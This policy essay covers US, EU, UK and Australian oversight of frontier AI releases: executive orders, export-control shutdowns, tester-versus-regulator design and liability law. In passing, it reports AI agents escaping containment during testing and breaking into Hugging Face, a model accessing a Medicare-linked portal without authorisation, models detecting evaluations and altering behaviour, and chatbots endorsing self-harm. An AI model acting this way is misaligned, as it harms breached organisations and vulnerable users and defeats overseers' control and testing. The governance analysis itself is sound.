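The US federal institute first gained access to models through agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. President Trump added a second means of access on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which covers AI and cybersecurity. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities.

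The order gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Officials develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The institute's parent agency, NIST, advises on the process, but the order does not list it among the bodies the director must consult about a particular model.

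A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the total delay can exceed 30 days, because the public usually gets a model after the partners do. An earlier draft proposed 90 days.

The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for AI models. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

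Officials finished the detailed framework in August and declined to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. Open models are exempt. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is responsible.

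Semafor reported concern within the industry that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer for a process they know so little about. The secrecy also favours established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right want the White House to publish the framework's text. In September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

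The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train a model to pass it. That reason does not apply to the definitions, the deadlines or the names of the officials in charge. The voluntary pact that President Trump sought from leading companies in September did little to clarify the arrangement.

### How export controls took two models offline

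Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or gives it to foreign nationals. Commerce can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

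On 12 June, ten days after the president signed his order, Anthropic received a letter of this kind. The letter barred it from letting any foreign national use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company decided that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

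American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Cooperating with the testers did not protect Anthropic from a later order from another part of the government. CEPA adds that the order came within 24 hours of another company's complaint, and that the alleged danger was the model's ability to fix faulty code.

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, although Bloomberg later obtained the letter. Critics suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department, which had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". But in *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis says it is also possible that the government had a legitimate security concern, or that its response was misguided or disproportionate. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

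The legal basis is also open to challenge. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review noted that it is unsettled whether an AI company exports anything when someone abroad types a prompt and receives a reply. If it does not, this power would cover much less than the Commerce Department assumed.

Anthropic had few ways to find out quickly whether the order was lawful. Congress exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but such a case may take far longer than 18 days.

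Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

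### Is this licensing in practice?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called these arrangements a "de facto AI model licensing system". He had already made the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He wrote there that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one because a company that receives a government request knows what happened to Anthropic.

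The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, but some conservatives and free-market analysts reached the same conclusion earlier. After the first two interventions, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a disguised preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

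A licensing system needs at least a rule against acting without permission and an authority that can grant or refuse permission. Events in June came close to such a system. The Commerce Department's letter imposed a licence requirement only for foreign users, but in practice it removed the models worldwide. OpenAI faced no formal prohibition but held back a finished product until officials agreed to a wider release.

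The evidence for a continuing system is weaker, consisting of two interventions in two weeks. The government reversed the first and ended the second within 18 days. The framework that followed reportedly excludes open models and many less advanced ones. Developers could refuse to take part without penalty under the executive order. Just Security argues in its analysis of the order that a mandatory scheme would need authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block one without it.

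No one can know how voluntary the framework is until a company refuses a request, and perhaps sues. Few companies would want to do that to a government that is also a large customer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces". That may be enough to get American developers to cooperate, but it gives Washington no leverage over Chinese ones.

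Conner's description therefore fits the effect of the June interventions better than their form. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal, but the companies had none of these protections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

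### The bills before Congress

Senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting. The developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar lead the talks.

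The draft would also override state AI laws. President Trump has sought this kind of preemption since at least December 2025, when he directed his advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). He needs Congress because an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The three-year override that could affect California's new bills comes from a second proposal, the draft Great American AI Act.

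Preemption probably makes the Senate bargain possible. Developers would accept a federal power to block their models in return for one set of rules, and Republicans who dislike regulation would get rid of the state laws. The effect on the public would depend on details that remain undecided. Preemption would mostly remove duplication if the federal law required at least as much testing and disclosure as California, New York and Illinois do. If it overrode the state laws before a federal agency was ready to test models, it would leave a gap in oversight, and a three-year override could cover several generations of models.

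Congress has enacted neither proposal. By mid-September, the Senate negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for the summer, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

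### Predictability, speed and appeal

| Route | Who decides | Public rules | Timing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes | Formal investigations possible five to six months after the first disclosure | Hearing before a fine; EU courts |
| US voluntary framework | NSA director designates models; several offices review them | Executive order only; framework unpublished | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None in the order |
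| US export-control order | Commerce Department | Statute public; letter and reasons withheld | Models offline within about a day; Fable 5 back after 18 days | Narrow |
| Senate draft | Undecided | No text by mid-September 2026 | Unknown | Federal court |

The European route is the most predictable. A developer can read its duties, follow the Code and estimate the largest possible fine. It also has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes one. But OpenAI disclosed its break-in in July, and the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation by early December, partly because its powers began only in August. Even so, a procedure that starts with dialogue and a request for documents seems poorly suited to a model that thousands of people could use in cyberattacks on the day of its release.

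The Commerce Department acted fast enough for such a case. But it also cut every customer off from the models for 18 days without publishing its reasons, which was excessive if the danger was minor. Speed makes mistakes more likely, so a power to act quickly needs an equally quick way to correct them. Rasser points out that the government has no standard process for evaluating security risks and no proportionate remedies. It might, for instance, have asked Anthropic to disable one dangerous function or limit it to vetted users while engineers worked on a fix.

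Secrecy makes errors harder to detect and makes abuse easier. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other, or holding back a company's model while a favoured competitor releases its own. He has no evidence that either has happened, but under the present framework the public might not find out if it did.

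Conner proposes that Congress let the executive temporarily restrict a model in an emergency, provided that it discloses the restriction and a court can review it. At least one developer, Anthropic, accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the export order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

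Establishing technical facts about a model requires a competent tester, and the Senate negotiators have not agreed who that should be. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. The Commerce Department already employs such experts at the federal institute.

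## Should the body that tests models also enforce the law?

Senator Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, but governments disagree about what those experts should be able to do when a model fails a test. Britain's AI Security Institute can only advise. Speaking for the government, Narayan told Parliament that the institute's role is to build evidence for government decisions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU's AI Office tests models and is part of the European Commission, which can fine their developers.

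Australia plans to set up a regulator alongside its advisory institute. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the regulator would enforce safety and security standards with significant penalties, and developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, calls this third-party evaluation, so the evaluator could be the institute, private auditors or both. The minister Andrew Charlton says the institute is already testing the most powerful models, so the regulator could use its work from the start.

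### Do developers tell more to a body that cannot punish them?

The usual argument for separation is that it makes developers more candid. A company can get expert help by showing a weakness to a research institute, but showing it to an enforcer may supply the evidence for a fine. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues for voluntary testing, citing NIST's work on facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted algorithms, which NIST ranks by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers use the rankings, so a good result helps sell the product. A frontier developer gains less from a test that may show its model can help someone build a weapon.

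Voluntary agreements have given institutes access to models, though many companies held back in the early months. How often companies still refuse is unknown. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer denies the British institute early access.

It is harder for a company to be candid about an incident, because it has bad news to report. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australia had no AI regulator for OpenAI to fear, yet the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department concluded that the timing and method of the company's first disclosure were inadequate.

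The EU has an enforcer, the AI Office, but fared no better. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so the episode is little evidence of how companies behave when they can be fined. Both cases also involve the same company, but the Australian one suggests that removing the threat of a fine is not enough to make a developer forthcoming.

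A testing body without enforcement powers also cannot promise that the rest of the government will not act against a developer. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline after officials had reviewed the model. No public evidence shows that the review led to the order, but a developer deciding how much to show an institute may still worry about where the institute's findings will go.

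Separating testing from enforcement should also keep researchers out of legal disputes. An enforcer's scientists may have to preserve evidence, clear their wording with lawyers and defend their methods against a company's experts. The AI Office has already begun legal work of this kind. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is too early to know whether this work will slow its research.

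### Who checks the tester's own standards?

An agency that designs a test and then rules on the results has little incentive to find flaws in the test. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) makes this criticism of Executive Order 14409, because the NSA helps write the classified hacking benchmarks that its director then applies. Without an outside check, a mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Developers also cannot confirm that officials apply the benchmarks equally to every company.

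Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would do the testing, and the NSA's director would make the decision. This division comes from FedRAMP, the American scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a product and officials decide whether to accept the risk. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year, or 3 to 7.5 times the American institute's annual budget.

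These centres would depend for money on the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, rather than on developers. They might well catch a badly run test, but they would be in a weaker position to tell their sponsor that the benchmark itself was wrong, and under the proposal the NSA would still help write it.

British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argue in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. On that view, an institute can measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker, but ministers must decide how much help is too much.

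### Scarce experts and findings that lead nowhere

The strongest practical reason to combine the two jobs is that few people can do either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that many British regulators lack technical AI expertise, resources and powers. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool as the institute, or rely on findings that its own staff could not assess. Australia has budgeted only about A$7.5 million a year for its institute, so losing even a few specialists to the regulator would weaken the institute.

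Combining testing and enforcement in one body doesn't create more experts. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Until the team grows, AI Founders expects it to mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). By October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

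Combining testing and enforcement should also make it more likely that somebody acts on a finding. The British committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Rost compared six ways of overseeing AI and rated the British institute "failing" on the power to correct or halt a system, and the EU's AI Act "adequate". Rost rated the institute higher on accountability, partly because it publishes evaluations and testing tools, while the Act relies heavily on companies assessing themselves. These are one researcher's judgements, made before the AI Office could enforce anything. The EU has shown that a tester can hold such powers, but the office has not yet restricted a model, so it is too early to tell whether it will use them well.

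The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the British institute into a regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. That would solve the access problem, but Parliament could also solve it by giving the institute a right of access and leaving fines and bans to another body. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a legal right to examine models separately from the lack of a power to stop them.

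### Independence from ministers

An institute can be separate from a regulator and still depend heavily on politicians. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the relevant Commons committee ten days after announcing that Britain's institute would replace "safety" with "security" in its name. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". Rost, by contrast, counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months. Either way, ministers could make the change without legislation because no legislation had created the institute.

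The American institute had the same weakness. Brookings described it in March 2025 as a temporary body and urged Congress to make it permanent by law. Congress had not done so when the Commerce Secretary gave the institute a new name and new duties that June.

A statute can protect an institute's remit without giving it enforcement powers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the British government promised a statutory footing that would strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. Ministers then became less definite. In March 2025, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about regulatory powers for the institute by restating the ambition to legislate on the most powerful models. In July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a similar question by saying that existing regulators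 were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

The AI Office has firmer legal protection because EU legislation sets its tasks, and a commissioner cannot cancel them just by making an announcement. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, so political leaders could still discourage the office from using its powers against American companies.

Legislation could also define an institute's duties to Parliament. In July 2026 British MPs asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for a reply and was then offered a date when members were away.

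### What air safety can teach

The United States has separated advice from enforcement in aviation for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them. Congress first put the board inside the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in a 1974 act, reasoning that investigators may have to criticise the department's own rules and officials.

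The US transportation secretary must answer the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The answers are public, which makes the board awkward to ignore but doesn't force anyone to agree with it. In 1996 a fuel-tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people. The board recommended measures against explosive vapour in tanks that year, but the Federal Aviation Administration did not issue a rule requiring them until 2008.

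Aviation also offers better evidence than AI does on how candidly people report problems. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and near misses. It soon concluded that the scheme would work better if someone other than the regulator received the reports, and the space agency NASA took over that role in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

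The aviation example supports separating the adviser from the enforcer, but not having an adviser alone. Pilots value the penalty waiver because the FAA could otherwise punish them, and a country with no AI enforcer has no penalty to waive.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the differences between two fields can be as instructive as the similarities. The same is true when comparing AI with aviation. The NTSB is independent of the regulator but can issue subpoenas, so it does not rely on manufacturers' goodwill the way the British institute relies on developers' goodwill.

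A more serious difference is that the NTSB mostly works after a crash, while an AI safety institute does its most important work before a model is released. In aviation, the FAA oversees the testing of a new aircraft and also decides whether it may fly, so the enforcer oversees the closest equivalent to a pre-deployment evaluation.

A body that both tests products and enforces the law can come to rely on the companies it regulates if it has too few experts, as the FAA did. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. House investigators later found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest that had put passengers at risk. An AI Office with 36 evaluators could come to rely on developers in a similar way.

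A crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one to know that an agent has escaped its controls. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. In research that Rost cites, models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy. Legal access to a model doesn't solve that problem, whichever body has the access.

### How the law can join two bodies

A government that separates its tester from its regulator needs legal links between them. Suppose an institute finds that a model's safeguards against requests for help with weapons are easy to defeat, and the developer disputes the result.

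**Information sharing.** The institute can send its evidence to the regulator only if a statute or its agreement with the developer permits it. A statute is safer because a developer cannot negotiate it away. It can also require sharing, whereas the American state disclosure laws only allow officials to pass on incident reports. The statute has to specify when the institute must share. In the Medicare case, according to PM&C, Australian agencies had procedures for malicious cyberattacks, but they did not consider the incident's wider implications early because they were unsure whether it was something new.

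The law could require the regulator to state within, say, 30 days whether it will act on the finding and why. The 90 days allowed in aviation would be too long for a model that is about to go on sale. The regulator could give the sensitive details to a parliamentary committee and publish the rest.

Through secondment, the institute can lend the regulator an engineer who understands the test, which partly answers the worry about splitting scarce experts. The engineer should not help decide a dispute over their own work. PM&C also recommends exploring secondments and staff exchanges with frontier developers. These would teach officials how the companies work, but they need rules on conflicts of interest because officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it.

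**Confidentiality.** The law can protect trade secrets and dangerous details, and limit how the regulator uses information a developer volunteers. It might let the regulator order a fix based on the institute's finding but require separate evidence for a fine. American courts cannot admit the NTSB's aviation accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts may be introduced by other means. If the protection is too broad, a developer could escape punishment for a danger it had long known about by showing it to the institute first. NASA's aviation reporting scheme excludes accidents and crimes to prevent this, and a scheme for AI would need similar exceptions.

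## What does liability add to testing?

People hurt by an AI system usually have to sue for compensation, because even if a regulator acts on every test result, its fines go to the state. The prospect of paying victims also gives a developer a reason to fix a weakness that an institute has found, whether or not anyone can order it to. The strength of that reason depends on how much the company could lose and how likely the victims are to win.

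### When a safeguard is worth buying

A company that must pay for the harm it causes will take precautions that cost less than the damages it can expect to avoid. Expected damages are the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard that costs $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $80 million a year, from $100 million to $20 million. A developer that has to pay for all the damage will buy the safeguard because it costs less than the harm it prevents.

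Now suppose the developer has only $2 billion. A court can order it to pay $10 billion, but it cannot lose more than it has. Cutting the risk by 0.8 percentage points therefore reduces its expected loss by 0.8% of $2 billion, or $16 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company does not buy it. On these figures, liability alone makes the safeguard worth buying only for a company with at least $6.25 billion in assets.

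Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this idea, taken from the economist Steven Shavell, to start-ups with little money that sell AI legal advice. Google could pay $10 billion in damages, but a developer that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 probably could not. Some catastrophes would cost more than any company owns.

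Weak legal claims have a similar effect to a developer's lack of money. If victims had only an even chance of winning, a developer rich enough to pay in full would expect the safeguard to save it $40 million, so it would not buy the safeguard either.

### The case for compulsory insurance

A government could deal with the shortage of money by requiring developers to insure against the whole loss. An insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year to cover the $10 billion loss without the safeguard, but only $20 million with it. Spending $50 million on the safeguard would therefore save the developer $80 million in premiums, even if it had only $2 billion. Requiring just $2 billion of cover would not give the developer enough reason to buy the safeguard, because its premium would fall by only $16 million.

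This works only if the insurer can tell which developers have the safeguard and how much it helps. An institute's tests could supply some of that information. Participants in a RAND panel expected insurers to reward careful companies with lower premiums and to require documentation, testing and monitoring (Saunders-Medina, 2025, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*). But insurers have no record of $10 billion AI accidents to help them work out whether a risk is 1% or 0.2%. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Partly for this reason, *Acting with AI* (2026) calls for tying liability to checks on how an AI agent behaves.

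Insurers also struggle to cover losses that arrive together. Most house fires happen independently, so premiums from many homes pay for a few fires. But a flaw in a widely used AI model could lead thousands of customers to file claims in the same week.

Nuclear power posed a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The act also caps their total liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) favours "strict, limited, and exclusive" liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents. The developer would pay without proof of fault, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but one below $6.25 billion would give the developer in the example too little reason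 to buy the safeguard.

### What insurers cover now

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, brokers generally expect existing business policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but catastrophic risks are "another story". *Acting with AI* notes that insurers, including Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, have begun to sell AI-specific liability insurance.

Other insurers have been limiting their coverage of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry, wrote the clauses. They are optional, so two businesses with the same chatbot may have quite different protection.

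Frontier developers have much less insurance than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, which is 3% of the loss in the example.

### What a victim has to prove

In the earlier example, a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues the developer for negligence, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put this idea in economic terms, reasoning that it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under that test, the developer should have bought the $50 million safeguard. Courts seldom have such figures, so they look at what the developer knew and what similar companies do.

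A developer that took enough care owes nothing under negligence, even if the attack succeeds. This makes the safeguard slightly more attractive to the company with $2 billion, because buying it would eliminate its entire expected liability of $20 million a year. The safeguard would still cost $30 million more than the company would save.

Under product liability, the hospital has to show that the model was defective, not that the developer was careless. The defect might be weak safeguards or the lack of a proper warning. American lawyers often call this strict liability, but many states' courts judge a design by comparing its risks with those of a feasible alternative, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care. The hospital would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies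 Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so it is unclear whether they will extend product liability to language models.

Under full strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The rule gives a company a reason to do less of the dangerous activity, as well as to do it more carefully, which matters if the danger comes from running thousands of hacking tests. But the developer would also pay for accidents that no sensible precaution could have prevented, so it might hold back a useful model.

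Under all of these rules, the hospital must still prove causation, which generally means showing that the attack would probably have failed without the model. An institute's comparison tests could help show this. Suppose 30 of 100 volunteers can carry out a certain attack with the model's help, and 10 of 100 can without it. The model then accounts for 20 of the 30 successes, so any one success probably depended on it.

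If only 15 volunteers succeed with the model, compared with 10 without it, the model accounts for 5 of the 15 successes, or a third. A hospital that sued the developer with no other evidence would lose, because a civil court requires a probability above 50% that the model caused the harm. Every other hospital in its position would also lose, so the developer would pay for none of the extra attacks, even though its model had made successful attacks 50% more common.

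The developer can also argue that the criminal, not the company, is responsible for the crime. Courts usually ask whether the developer could have foreseen that kind of misuse.

### Europe makes proof easier

EU legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still deciding. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness to hold a manufacturer liable for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the loss of private data.

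Claimants must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it.

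Public testing could affect these cases in two ways. Courts must take account of a recall or other safety intervention by an authority, so an order from the European Commission against a model would strengthen a victim's claim. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Some countries may restrict this defence, but where it exists, a published test that exposes the weakness would make it very hard to use.

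Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help the hospital or a company such as Hugging Face. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have helped claimants who had to prove carelessness under national law. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and legislators, and withdrew it that October. Businesses therefore still depend on the negligence rules of 27 countries.

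### The American suits

American claimants have to win these arguments case by case. The best-known early suit concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after long exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother's claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

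The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a February 2026 order in which a California court coordinated twelve suits against the company. The claimants allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves. Five of the eight suits discussed in the motion behind the order were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One court will now handle shared pre-trial questions, including those about whether the model GPT-4o was defective.

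By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families who don't yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

| Case | Court | Status in early December 2026 |
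|---|---|---|
| Death of Sewell Setzer (Character.AI) | Federal, Florida | Settled, January 2026 |
| ChatGPT product liability cases | State, San Francisco | 33 coordinated suits pending |
| Murder-suicide linked to ChatGPT | Federal, California | Judge let it proceed, April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | Federal, Florida | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | State, Florida | Filed June 2026; pending |
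| Eight other states against OpenAI | State courts | Filed October 2026; pending |
| California against OpenAI | State, San Francisco | Filed November 2026; pending |

In the case of the man who killed his mother and then himself, the judge decided only that related state cases did not justify a pause, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. The Florida State case tests foreseeability more directly. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

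State attorneys general have an easier task in one respect, because many of their claims concern what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, under its deceptive trade practices law and for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded promises of safety. If a company advertised a product as safe while its own tests showed otherwise, a state may be able to win without proving that the product caused a particular death.

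Companies have changed their products since the suits began, though only after children had died. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. Both companies were also under pressure from journalists, legislators and regulators, so nobody can say how much the prospect of damages contributed.

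### The Hugging Face break-in in court

California's suit of 16 November 2026 concerns harm from a developer's own testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It alleges that the company deliberately removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in an environment with known flaws, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The complaint also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

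Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. A company cannot patch a flaw that nobody has found, but Bonta argues more broadly that OpenAI knew its models were good at finding such flaws and should have contained and watched them accordingly.

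Bonta relies on two general laws, which cover unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, and American states and cities have brought nuisance claims against makers of lead paint and opioids. These laws let the state act on an event that its own disaster agency said fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. Bonta wants penalties, an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and the surrender of profits from the risky practices. Hugging Face would have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

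OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That reply may hurt OpenAI, because the break-in was easier to foresee if every developer knew that agents could escape. But if no developer has solved the problem, Bonta may struggle to show what precaution a careful company would have taken. He could still point to closer monitoring, which would not have required a scientific advance.

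The RAND panel had predicted in October 2024 that lawsuits over hacking might target the AI's developer instead of the company that was breached. The panellists were thinking of criminals misusing a model. In this case the developer was running the agents itself, so it can't blame a criminal for misusing them.

### An institute's report as evidence

An institute could provide evidence that a harm was foreseeable, which Bonta has had to assemble from OpenAI's own statements. Suppose the institute tells a developer in March that a simple prompt bypasses a model's safeguards against helping hackers. The developer releases the model unchanged in April, and hackers use it to attack a hospital in June. The hospital could use the March report to show that the developer knew of the danger, and perhaps that a fix was available.

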